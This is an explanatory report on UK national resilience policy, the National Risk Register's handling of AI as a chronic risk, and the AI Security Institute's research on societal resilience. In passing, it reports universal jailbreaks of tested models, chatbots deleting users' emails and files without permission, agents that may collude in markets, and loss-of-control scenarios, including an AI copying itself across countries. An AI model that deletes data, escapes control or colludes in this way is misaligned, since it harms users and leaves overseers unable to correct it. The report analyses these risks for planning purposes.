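# The UK Government Resilience Framework and societal resilience to AI

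## The 2022 Resilience Framework and the plan that followed it

The UK Government Resilience Framework is a national plan, running to 2030, to make the United Kingdom better able to cope with emergencies of every kind. It covers floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks, power cuts and cyber attacks, among others. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other government departments, published it on 19 December 2022 (UK Government, 2022). The 2022 text mentions "rapid technological change", and machine learning as a tool for the government's own analysts, but does not name AI as a danger. The first progress report, published a year later, addresses AI.

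Ministers had promised a resilience strategy in the 2021 Integrated Review of security, defence, development and foreign policy. By then, the pandemic had exposed weaknesses in the country's preparations. Officials gathered almost 400 responses to a public call for evidence and consulted more than 1,000 people and organisations. The resulting Framework was more modest than first planned. In July 2021 remarks that touched on humanity's prospects against AI, Penny Mordaunt, then a Cabinet Office minister, had envisaged a full strategy and a "fundamental step change", according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework*. The centre, a think tank that works on extreme risks, still called the Framework a welcome first step.

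The UK Government defined resilience as the country's ability to anticipate, assess, prevent, mitigate, respond to and recover from disruptive events, whether natural, accidental or malicious. Anticipation, assessment and prevention are the new elements. British emergency planning began as civil defence against war, broadened in the 1980s to cover all hazards, and adopted the term "resilience" in the early 2000s. The government concluded that at each stage the system had failed to act early on problems and address their causes.

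The Framework concentrates on what is useful against many dangers and leaves plans for particular ones to other strategies. Fires, floods and terrorist attacks can all cause mass casualties, so a health service that can handle mass casualties is better prepared for all three. Similarly, a company that loses access to its computer systems needs a way to keep working, whether the cause is a flood or a hacker.

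### Three principles and six themes

The first principle is a shared understanding of risk. Companies and councils cannot prepare for risks they do not know about, so the government committed to publishing more of its classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) in the public National Risk Register.

The second is prevention rather than cure. The UK Government acknowledged that most of its spending on emergencies went on response and recovery, and argued that prevention is cheaper. It cited an Environment Agency figure of £12 in avoided flood damage for every £1 spent advising on planning applications. It also compared the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak, which cost around £8 billion, with the 2007 outbreak, which cost £150 million after improvements in the response. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The flood figure is the agency's own and covers one activity, and two outbreaks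 can differ in much more than how well officials handled them. The foot-and-mouth comparison is also, strictly, an argument for better response rather than for prevention.

The third principle is whole-of-society resilience, in which the state shares the work of preparing for emergencies with businesses, charities, communities and households. Everyone who can look after themselves should be ready to do so, which frees responders to help those who cannot.

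The framework sets out six themes under its principles: risk, responsibility and accountability, partnerships, communities, investment, and skills. Each theme has its own commitments, most with a target date of 2025 or 2030.

### Who does what, and where the model fails

Most emergencies are handled without ministers. British practice follows subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should be made at the lowest appropriate level. In England, 38 Local Resilience Forums bring together the police, fire and ambulance services, councils, the NHS and others to plan for emergencies in their area. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 places the legal duties on the member organisations. Category 1 responders, such as the emergency services and councils, must plan for emergencies and act on those plans. Category 2 responders, such as energy networks and railway operators, must cooperate and share information.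 Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own arrangements for devolved matters.

At national level, each risk in the NSRA has a lead government department that is responsible for planning for it and leading the response. The Cabinet Office supports the departments and runs COBR, which brings ministers and officials together in a crisis. The public receives advice, and businesses outside regulated sectors receive guidance. Under the 2022 plan, these businesses also receive voluntary standards, with regulation reserved for the highest-priority cases.

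The lead-department model gives responsibility for a danger to the department that knows most about it and has the contacts and powers to deal with it. The UK Government said in 2022 that this works in the vast majority of cases, but described Covid-19 as an exception. Officials had understood the risk of pandemic influenza but treated it as a health emergency, so there was little planning outside the healthcare sector. Covid-19 then affected every part of the economy and society, and no single department could lead the response.

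The system's weakness is how it allocates risks. Each risk goes to a department according to its cause, and that department plans for the consequences it can deal with itself. This works when the consequences stay within that department's area. A pandemic also affects areas run by other departments, which have no plans of their own for dealing with it. In 2020 the civil service had to improvise. The equivalent of 40,000 full-time staff worked on Covid-19, almost 3,000 people moved between departments, and other programmes stopped or paused to release staff.

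The government compounded the first error with a second by basing its reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible form of a risk used for planning, on influenza. Its planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread, according to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office's report on a year of implementation. This corrects the scenario but does not address ownership, since a department can plan for every kind of pathogen and still leave out schools and employers.

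In 2022 ministers made only cautious changes to the ownership of risks, keeping the lead department model and promising clearer roles for each risk. The Resilience Action Plan (UK Government, 2025) went further by giving the Cabinet Office a leadership role alongside the lead department in "whole-of-system" crises. In a national power outage, for example, the energy department would concentrate on restoring electricity with the grid operator, other departments would handle the effects on their own sectors, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate the response. This addresses the Covid-19 problem, at least for dangers that officials have already recognised as whole-of-system. It is harder to deal with a danger that they assign to a single department and recognise as whole-of-system too late, which is roughly what happened with pandemic influenza.

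### From the Framework to the Resilience Action Plan

A year after publishing the Framework, the UK Government (2023) reported in its implementation update that it had appointed a Head of Resilience, revised the list of lead departments, brought a mobile-phone alert system into service and chosen eight areas to pilot stronger Local Resilience Forums. In the foreword, Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, mentioned early misuse of AI. The government also named AI among the chronic risks, which build slowly and can make emergencies more likely or more serious, and listed the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 as progress under the Framework heading "prevention rather than cure". The government has therefore linked the Framework to AI policy, but the link is weak because the update does not trace the summit to any commitment made in 2022.

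The government changed in July 2024, and the new ministers ordered a review of resilience. The Action Plan of July 2025 was its outcome, as Pat McFadden, the minister in charge, told Parliament in a statement on the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2025). The plan keeps the 2022 definition of resilience almost word for word and replaces the six themes with three objectives:

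1. Continuously assess how resilient the country is, so as to direct money and effort.
2. Enable the whole of society to increase its own resilience.
3. Strengthen the core public sector system.

The plan also rejects the Covid-19 public inquiry's recommendation for an independent statutory body, covering the whole UK, to assess preparedness for the largest emergencies. The UK Government accepted the need for outside scrutiny but argued that it could not hand responsibility for its own plans to an outsider. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a body can assess plans without taking over responsibility for them. The government proposed instead that panels of experts with outside chairs examine plans and make recommendations several times a year. The Cabinet Office ran a pilot in December 2025 but had not launched the full programme by July 2026.

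In September 2022 the Cabinet Office split its resilience staff into a Resilience Directorate for long-term preparation and a COBR Unit for crises. The reasoning was understandable, since people who handle emergencies seldom have time to prevent the next one. A year later the Cabinet Office said the split had given both tasks more stability and capacity. In 2025 the two halves merged again as the COBR Directorate. The Cabinet Office described the merger as supporting "a pivot to practical delivery" but did not explain how it would now keep immediate crises from displacing long-term work.

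The same 2026 report has one paragraph on AI. It describes "large, overlapping risks" to the economy, jobs and social trust, and warns of deepfakes that spread false news and lower trust in institutions. Its response is to continue exploring these challenges. None of the actions in the report's progress tables is specifically about AI.

### What became of the 2022 commitments

The Cabinet Office now measures its progress against the Action Plan, and its 2026 report does not mention the Framework. Readers have to compare the documents to find out what happened to the Framework's original commitments. Here is one from each theme.

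| Theme | Commitment made in 2022 | Due | Position by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Annual statement to Parliament on risk and resilience | 2025 | Met; first statement in December 2023 |
| Responsibility and accountability | Pilot stronger Local Resilience Forums in England | 2025 | Met on a smaller scale; five areas, not the eight chosen in 2023 |
| Partnerships | Resilience standards across the private sector | 2030 | Changed in emphasis; guidance, training and advice so far |
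| Communities | Better guidance for local responders on vulnerable groups | 2025 | Met; updated guidance out by July 2025 |
| Investment | A coordinated, prioritised approach to government spending on resilience | 2030 | No entry in the 2026 progress tables |
| Skills | A UK Resilience Academy | 2025 | Met; opened in April 2025 |

The government made the most progress on promises that the Cabinet Office could carry out by itself. The Cabinet Office restarted national exercises and in 2025 ran Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history. Eight standing panels of outside experts now challenge the NSRA. A first public survey on risk and preparedness appeared in July 2025.

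The government has been slower to keep promises that required others to give something up. In 2022 ministers promised to clarify by 2025 who is responsible for what in each NSRA risk, which was a direct lesson of Covid-19. The revised list of 2023 named the lead departments, but the fuller statement of what those departments must do was still due in autumn 2026. The plan to map what each department spends on resilience, and compare it with the risks, no longer appears in the reporting. Without that map, nobody can tell whether money has moved from dealing with emergencies to preventing them.

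The UK Government had also promised a measure of social vulnerability as an open tool for local responders and charities. The closest successor to this is the Risk Vulnerability Tool, which estimates how many people a given emergency would disproportionately affect. In July 2025 the tool was available to the UK and devolved governments through a secure platform, and local access was still to come.

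### "Whole of society" in practice

Much of what the public has seen is advice. In his foreword to the Action Plan, McFadden suggested looking out for vulnerable neighbours and keeping bottled water and a torch at home. A government website gives fuller guidance, and a campaign called "Be Ready" followed in autumn 2026.

The policy also involves businesses and charities, which took part in Exercise Pegasus. The Resilience Academy trains people from companies and voluntary groups as well as officials, and planned to reach over 4,000 people in its first year. A fund of up to £2.5 million will support the organisations that help charities prepare. It runs from October 2026 to March 2029, which works out to at most about £1 million a year across England.

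Each group's obligations have barely changed. In July 2025 ministers consulted on a legal duty for Category 1 responders to "establish and maintain" partnerships with voluntary, community and faith groups. The Cabinet Office reported that by December they had retreated to further analysis and considering non-statutory options. Companies have also kept most of their freedom. The Action Plan notes that the government has few legal means of intervening quickly when a company's behaviour threatens to cause an emergency, and leaves the question to a review of the 2004 Act. The UK Resilience Forum, where all these groups meet, has had to start again. It dates from 2021 and met twice in 2023 under the Deputy Prime Minister, yet the 2026 report announces its "inaugural meeting" for that autumn.

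Whole-of-society resilience has meant information, training and invitations, with very little new obligation on anyone and very little new money for those outside the state. On 16 November 2026, in the harshest recent assessment, *Are we ready?*, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee called for a faster and more binding approach. It concluded that the country is underprepared and that the government "appears complacent". The committee found dozens of strategies, plans and committees with "resilience" in the title, most of them unconnected to the others. It argued that current plans mostly deal with one emergency at a time and not with a "polycrisis", in which several strike together or set each other off.

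Officials know about this last problem. The 2022 Framework defines both cascading and compound risks, and the Cabinet Office has been testing a digital platform that shows the effects of risks that occur together. The committee's complaint is about the plans themselves, and on that point it agrees with the government's own account of Covid-19, in which a known danger spread beyond the department that had planned for it.

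The committee cited a warning from the Director of MI5, the domestic security service, that AI is "supercharging" a range of threats, among them cyber attacks and efforts to make biological weapons. This describes AI as worsening dangers already on the government's list.

The proposed remedies rely mainly on law and central authority. UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) recommends a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, a single national strategy with measurable objectives, and statutory status and sustainable funding for Local Resilience Forums. Businesses essential to national resilience would have statutory duties, and there would be regular stress tests across sectors. Peers also wanted wider cyber security regulation and judged that the government's legislation was "not keeping pace", as Martin (2026) reported in *British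 government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. For communities, they recommended registers of local volunteers, resilience hubs and shelters, and lessons in resilience from primary school onwards, according to the London Emergencies Trust's *Lords report warns the UK is underprepared* (2026). They welcomed "Be Ready" as a start and thought the public would respond to franker talk about the risks with trust rather than alarm.

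## How the UK assesses national risks and where AI falls

The government uses the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) to decide which emergencies to plan for. Companies, charities and local planners use its public version, the National Risk Register. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. It contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, but omits some highly sensitive risks. The government classes AI as a chronic risk and analyses it in a separate document, using a different method and without scoring it.

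### From a danger to a score

The department responsible for a risk starts the assessment by identifying it and writing a reasonable worst-case scenario. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) explains that this scenario leaves out highly unlikely extremes. For flooding, this means planning for something worse than the most likely flood, so that the plan still works in a bad one, without trying to cover the worst flood imaginable, which nobody could afford.

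The department then estimates how likely the scenario is. It looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, but only two for malicious risks such as terrorism and cyber attacks, because these threats change much faster. Likelihood and impact each get a score from 1 to 5.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
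| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic |

The likelihood bands are wide. Each limit is five times the previous one, so a risk can become four times as likely, rising from 6% to 24%, and keep the same score. The verbal labels help little because they vary between sources. The government describes a 5–25% chance of a pandemic as "high", while Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the same band as "highly unlikely".

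The two time periods also make scores hard to compare. If an event is equally likely every year, a 5–25% chance over two years is roughly a 12–51% chance over five. A cyber attack with a likelihood score of 4 is therefore much more likely than a flood with the same score.

To assess impact, the department considers harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The most severe consequences drive the overall score, so a scenario with few deaths can still rank highly if it stops essential services. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a "moderate" score for the new cyber attack scenarios means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

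Panels of experts from industry, local services, charities and universities then challenge the assessment, partly to guard against groupthink. Scores can change between editions. In 2026, for example, the government raised the impact score for a water infrastructure failure to 5 after further analysis indicated much greater effects on essential services than it had expected.

The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, a review of the NSRA method, explains that departments and Local Resilience Forums use the NSRA's results to write response plans and build the capacity to carry them out. Officials can still plan for a risk that is not in the NSRA, but this process will not prompt them to.

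### A worked example: digital resilience failure

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed Windows computers around the world. Defence Online (2026) reported that a new entry in the 2026 register, "digital resilience failure", draws on lessons from that outage.

The scenario is much more severe than the 2024 event it is based on. Communications, emergency services, transport, border control, financial systems and broadcasting shut down, and smartphones and other smart devices fail on a wide scale, whereas people's phones kept working in 2024. As the worst-case method requires, officials took a real failure and asked how much worse a similar one could plausibly be.

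Because the scenario is an accident, its likelihood score covers a five-year period. The UK Government's risk matrix scores it 4 for likelihood, a 5–25% chance, and 4 for impact. Both scores are very uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine reports ranges of one band either side, from 1% to over 25% for likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic for impact.

The register also has new entries for cyber attacks on data centres, a water company and police systems. In the water scenario, an intruder plants destructive software in the company's control systems, and recovery could take several months. Each of the three attacks has a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact. The government therefore expects an accidental failure of shared technology to do more harm than an attack on any one of these targets.

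A risk's NSRA score does not measure how well the country would cope with it. In a written parliamentary answer republished by Parallel Parliament, the department responsible for digital infrastructure described how it scores risks through the NSRA, but acknowledged that it had made no overall assessment of UK resilience to the loss of digital services.

The government lists this entry under "technology and AI" in its account of what changed in 2026, but the entry concerns dependence on vulnerable technology in general. A failure at an AI provider that many organisations relied on would affect a hospital or a bank in much the same way as a failure in other technology they depend on.

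### Acute and chronic risks

An acute risk is a discrete event, such as a flood, heatwave or cyber attack, that may need an emergency response. A chronic risk, such as climate change, is a continuing challenge that gradually erodes a country's economy, security or way of life, and governments address it mainly through policy.

The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis*, published on 8 July 2025, was its first dedicated assessment of medium and long-term risks. It covers 26 of them, from antimicrobial resistance to skills shortages. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science produced it. They considered chronic risks too systemic and enduring for the usual estimates of probability and impact to work well, so they instead gathered evidence, ran workshops on possible futures and mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another.

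The *Chronic Risks Analysis* lists "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence" as one of five technology risks, alongside cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms, the dominance of global technology companies and end-to-end encryption. Its assessments summarise current evidence and describe vulnerabilities, possible futures and causal links to other risks. They also give examples of mitigations, with the warning that these "may not represent current government policy", so an entry does not commit any department to act.

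The government also suggests an exercise for companies and other organisations. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short scenarios in which they combine. It follows one scenario through its consequences for up to 20 years and beyond, then chooses its own countermeasures. In the government's example, AI and a skills shortage together do more damage than either would alone. AI-designed ransomware makes cyber attacks more frequent and severe, and many firms remain exposed because they cannot hire enough skilled people to defend their systems.

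This is a good way to find connections that a list of separate risks would miss, but it leaves open what the government itself will do. In April 2026, MPs from four parties asked the government to give Parliament and the public the analysis behind its management of the chronic technology risks, including AI (Berry, Collins and colleagues, 2026).

The analysis also describes the risks at one point in time, and ministers plan a new one before the end of this Parliament, which could last until 2029. That timetable suits a slow-moving risk such as biodiversity loss better than AI. In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the Government Office for Science cites figures from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They show that the length of software tasks leading models can complete about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

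### How AI enters the scores

AI can still affect the scores of acute risks. At every update of the NSRA and the register, each risk's owner must give evidence of how chronic risks appear in acute events, interact with them and make them worse. The UK Government explicitly names AI among the chronic risks they must consider. This requirement is the clearest formal link between AI and national emergency planning.

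The government gives cyber attack as an example. AI can automate the launch of attacks, making them faster and more efficient and allowing less skilled people to carry them out. In principle, the risk assessment method can account for each of these effects. A serious attack becomes more likely if more people can mount one, and its impact may also increase if faster attacks leave defenders less time to contain them.

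The published scores are too coarse to show much of AI's effect on these risks. Each score covers one severe scenario, and AI could multiply ordinary attacks without making that scenario much more likely. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee put attempted cyber attacks on the UK's defence system alone at over 90,000 a year. The likelihood bands are also so wide that even a severe attack could become several times as likely without its score changing. Nobody outside government can tell how much of the 5–25% likelihood given for an attack on a water company is due to AI.

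The duty to consider chronic risks is firmer than the approach to emergencies that happen at the same time. Policy makers are only "encouraged" to identify linked and compound risks at each update, as Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) told Parliament in March in *National Security*.

### Where loss of control sits

The rule works best where AI helps people cause a kind of harm already on the list. It is harder to apply to loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside human control, because there is no obvious acute risk to attach it to.

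In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next National Risk Register would include such scenarios. In his written answer of 25 February, *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) did not say whether it would. He said that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk and that the Chronic Risks Analysis covers it. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which covers "the full spectrum of AI risks", including loss of control. He did not describe the scenarios or give their likelihood or impact.

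The UK Government announced no change to how it treats AI in the July 2026 edition of the register, and it still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk. The additions it announced cover cyber attacks, failures of digital systems and data infrastructure, interference in democracy, disruption to criminal justice and damage to the gas network. None of them covers loss of control over AI. The government says it continues to monitor how AI affects the risks in the register.

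There are good reasons to treat AI as a chronic risk. It changes many risks at once, so a single entry for "AI" would either duplicate existing entries, such as those on cyber attacks, or be too vague to plan from. Many of the useful measures are policies, such as rules for how companies test and release their systems, which have to be in place long before an emergency. AI would also be difficult to score, because officials can use long records to estimate the risk of floods but have very little comparable experience of losing control of an AI system.

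But a serious AI incident could be sudden. If a system escaped control and began disrupting essential services, it would be a discrete event needing an emergency response, which is how the government defines an acute risk. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's answer to a related question, Narayan (2026) says the science department is preparing for "the possibility of very rapid progress", which does not sound like gradual erosion.

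The government could also list AI as both a chronic risk, for its broad effects, and an acute one, for loss of control. It already lists climate change as chronic and heatwaves as acute, and likewise separates changes in terrorism from terrorist attacks. Cyber security has an entry of each kind too. Listing AI as a chronic risk is therefore no reason to leave a sudden AI emergency out of the register, and Jarvis's answer does not address the possibility of listing both.

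Uncertainty about the odds need not prevent the register from scoring a risk from AI. The register already scores a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, "disease X", at 5–25% with a catastrophic impact. Past pandemics provide a better basis for that estimate than anything available for AI, but an entry can carry a wide range, as the one for digital resilience failure does.

An entry for AI would matter most to people outside central government, because local planners can hardly prepare for a scenario that is in another department's register and that ministers have not described to them. Local Resilience Forums compile registers for their own areas, and the guide to the 2026 edition gives examples of each English forum's priorities. Gloucestershire and Nottinghamshire mention cyber security, and Thames Valley mentions reliance on technology. None of the forums' examples mentions AI, though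 the guide does not claim to list every priority.

### Planning for more than one future

Adding only one loss-of-control scenario could repeat the mistake of basing pandemic plans on influenza, because a real incident might differ in the details the plans depended on.

The 2026 register still describes one reasonable worst case for disease X, in which up to half the population has symptoms. The UK Government acknowledges that the real share could be higher or lower, and is due to move to multiple scenarios from 2027. The Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended building scenarios to explore uncertainty and understand a risk's wider effects.

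The choice of scenario would matter at least as much for AI. Preparations for an AI-assisted attack on a water company would have limited use against an AI system that had copied itself across several countries, and none against a sudden loss of jobs.

The Government Office for Science has already applied this kind of thinking to AI. Its report *AI Scenarios 2030*, published on 15 June 2026, updates scenarios from 2023 and describes five ways AI could develop by 2030. The office worked on the report with the science department and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI.

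| Scenario | AI capability by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption; security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Better than humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Wide adoption and considerable job losses; security measures struggle |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most humans at most cognitive tasks | Labour markets adapt, international standards keep systems mostly secure and the economy booms |
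| Transformation Economy | Equal to most humans at most cognitive tasks | Widespread job losses; profits go largely overseas |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Strong growth and widespread job losses; misaligned systems, which do not act as intended, pose severe risks |

The scenarios differ on six uncertainties: how fast AI improves, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, what it does to jobs and how far countries cooperate. For the original set, the office gave five uncertainties two extreme outcomes each, which made 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five that were most diverse and informative. In 2026 the office separated job losses from adoption to make the sixth uncertainty and rewrote the evidence.

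The experts chose the scenarios for variety, so the middle one is not a best guess. The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods. It argues that some uncertainty is too deep for more data or calculation to resolve, and that a department should instead test its policies against several futures. For example, a cyber defence plan that works in Slow Burn might fail in Open Frontier, where capable AI is much more widely available. Testing the plan against both would show the department which assumption it depends on.

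However, the five scenarios leave a gap. Security is among the stronger features of both scenarios in which AI progress continues at its current rate, and it is weak only where progress slows or takes off. A department that used the five unchanged would never test a plan against steady progress with poor security, which is a plausible combination. The office does say that the real future will mix elements of several scenarios, so a careful team could add this combination itself.

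The scenarios also leave out any action by the UK government, because they are designed to test such action. On that basis, the office concludes that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms". It says that systems operating outside human control are among the risks that could do significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability, which strengthens the case for planning now.

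Unlike risk scores, the scenarios do not include likelihoods, so ministers cannot use them to decide how much to spend on AI compared with floods or power cuts. The office encourages policy teams to adopt the five scenarios as a common baseline, but this is voluntary, and the report is "not a statement of policy". The owners of acute risks, by contrast, must account for AI at every update of the NSRA.

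## The AI Security Institute's research on societal resilience

The owners of risks such as cyber attack can account for AI only if they know how people use it and what goes wrong. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the science department, is partly responsible for informing them. AISI tests powerful models before companies release them, and since 2024 it has also funded and carried out research on the society that uses them.

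### What a test before release leaves out

In a pre-release test, researchers give a model a set of tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and measure how well it does. This measures the model's abilities, but whether anyone comes to harm also depends on how many criminals get access to it, how quickly hospitals and water companies repair their software, and whether staff can keep working manually if systems fail.

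The gap is wider for agents, AI systems that take a series of actions on a user's behalf. A company that sells an agent often buys the underlying model from another company and adds its own tools, so the same model may answer questions in one product and move money in another. The AI Agent Index (2025), a survey of 30 agents, therefore concludes that evaluating the model alone is insufficient. Other effects appear only over time or when several systems interact. A ten-minute session cannot show how a month of daily conversation affects a lonely person, and two trading agents that behave sensibly alone may destabilise a market together.

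Governments cannot count on safeguards inside the model either. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, AISI said it had found "universal jailbreaks", attacks that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. Some had become much harder to find. But removing the safeguards from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download for free, takes few resources.

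Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues set out an alternative in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), which AISI cited when it opened its grants programme. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a post by one of the paper's authors, gives three reasons for not relying only on measures applied to the model. Powerful AI is getting cheaper to build, so more people will be able to build it. Safeguards fail, and some developers use none. Many capabilities are useful to both attackers and defenders, so removing them from a model also hinders defenders.

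The paper describes harm from AI as a chain of five steps. Most safety work acts on the early steps, to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, while adaptation acts on the last three. For example, if AI could write and send convincing scam emails by itself, the police could deter scammers from using it by visibly enforcing the law (avoidance), email providers could improve their spam filters (defence), and banks or insurers could compensate victims (remedy). Remedy works well when money is stolen but badly after a biological attack.

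The post uses the car as its historical example. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing, which the author attributes to seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. This is a fair example of successful adaptation, but it came after decades of deaths. The author accepts that AI is spreading unusually fast.

AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time society has to adapt between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and malicious actors being able to use it. Strong safeguards on the leading models lengthen this buffer, and capable open-weight models shorten it. In July 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

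### Systemic AI safety and its grants

AISI calls research on these problems systemic AI safety, which it defines as understanding and reducing the broader risks of deploying AI across society, "beyond the capabilities of individual models". A capability test shows whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, while systemic research examines how vulnerable the grid is and how to protect it. AISI's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* makes the same distinction for misinformation. The programme's scope included helping people trust genuine content when AI output is often unreliable, but not training a model to make fewer factual errors.

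Ministers announced £8.5 million for the grants programme at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government in £8.5m Bid to Tackle AI Cyber-Threats*. AISI opened the call on 15 October 2024, offering up to £200,000 per project. It wanted to gain an initial understanding of the risks in important sectors, expand the research community and find some promising mitigations to develop later.

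More than 300 teams applied. Outside reviewers shortlisted 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose the final 20, which it announced in April 2025 in *Strengthening AI resilience*. Even if every project received the maximum, the awards would total £4 million, less than half the sum announced in Seoul. The technology journalist Thom Carter reported at the time that the best proposals could become longer projects with further funding. AISI had announced no second phase on its blog by late October 2026, although it has invited researchers in this field to apply to its separate Challenge Fund.

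One award went to Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, to study AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents and how to prevent public disorder. In February 2026 the Turing's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, where Stockwell works, published a report on the same subject. Its researchers identified at least 15 major crises worldwide between July 2024 and December 2025 that were accompanied by AI-driven information threats (Poland Insight, *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*). They urged ministers to prepare a crisis response strategy specifically for AI (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). The count is good evidence that the problem recurs, but it does not show how many people believed the material or whether it led to public disorder.

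Researchers at King's College London and the University of Edinburgh are running experiments in which AI agents play games, to see whether the agents compete or collude without being designed to. In markets, collusion between pricing or trading agents could harm customers without any human intending it. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham is developing ways to investigate systemic AI incidents and learn from them.

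Not every award fits AISI's definition, which excluded work on models themselves. AISI describes one strand of the portfolio as improving decision theory so that AI systems make safer and more aligned choices.

### The Societal Resilience Team

AISI also built a team of its own. In May 2025, AISI's *Our Research Agenda* listed societal resilience as a new activity and admitted how little the government knew. It was unclear how critical sectors were using advanced AI, how fast they would adopt more of it, and how well British society would cope. The Societal Resilience Team introduced itself that July, in AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, with four priorities:

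- **Critical overreliance.** The people who run energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications could come to depend on AI so heavily that its errors cause accidents or widespread failures.
- **Emotional dependence.** Companion chatbots and other human-like systems could manipulate users or foster unhealthy attachments, especially among young and vulnerable people.
- **Fraud and crime.** Criminals already use AI to make scams more convincing and to run them faster and on a larger scale.
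- **Financial instability.** Trading agents that react to one another could make markets more volatile and contribute to a crash.

The team chose risks that current or near-term AI makes possible, that could cause serious harm, and that it thought it could track and reduce. The last condition is sensible for a small team, but it favours harms that leave data.

The team also set itself four tasks. It aims to map who uses AI and for what, including uses that employers have not approved, and then to measure which groups and systems are most vulnerable and how individual harms could cascade into a wider crisis. It also plans to build indicators that track the risks as AI changes, and to stress-test mitigations ranging from technical safeguards to new policies.

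AISI's published work in 2026 is strongest on mapping and monitoring, some of it done by outside researchers. With AISI funding, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience collected nearly 700 real cases from October to March in which chatbots misbehaved, some by deleting emails and files without permission. The number of cases rose fivefold in that time, according to TechCentral.ie's *UK research reveals how AI chatbots are increasingly ignoring human instructions* (2026). Collecting such cases can reveal behaviour that pre-release tests missed, but the increase is harder to interpret because people were also giving agents more to do during those months. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), a study ISD published in July with AISI's support, found that chatbots pose a radicalisation risk distinct from that of social media or online extremist communities.

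AISI developed a way to measure how far text-based models can assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. This is useful, but it is another test of models and does not measure how well banks or their customers resist fraud. AISI also ran a pilot study of AI and workplace productivity with the government's Future of Work Unit, and in May 2026 it agreed a partnership with Microsoft that includes research on societal resilience. Most of its blog posts in 2026 still concerned the capabilities and behaviour of models. None was devoted to critical overreliance, although that is the priority closest to the infrastructure failures the Cabinet Office plans for.

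### Agents, companions and persuasion

The largest mapping exercise is *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a project with the Bank of England. The researchers monitored public collections of tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting an agent to a browser, a calendar or a cryptocurrency wallet. They found 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026, and estimated each tool's use from its downloads. Tools that let an agent change something, rather than only read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of use. According to AISI, the number of servers offering tools that can make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later. Many of these servers handle cryptocurrency transactions that may be irreversible.

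The download figures give a financial regulator only an early warning of where agent use is heading. A download does not prove that an agent used the tool, and the figures exclude private tools. Software and IT work accounted for 90% of downloads, and about half the downloads of action tools came from the United States. The Bank of England cannot use the figures to determine how much money agents move in Britain.

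AISI has better evidence on emotional dependence because its researchers ran a controlled experiment. In a representative survey of 2,028 British adults, a third had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Such use has since increased, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026).

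In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned those 2,028 people to talk to one of five versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The researchers made them with a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal calculations that strengthens or weakens a trait. This let them vary warmth as a drug trial varies the dose. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later.

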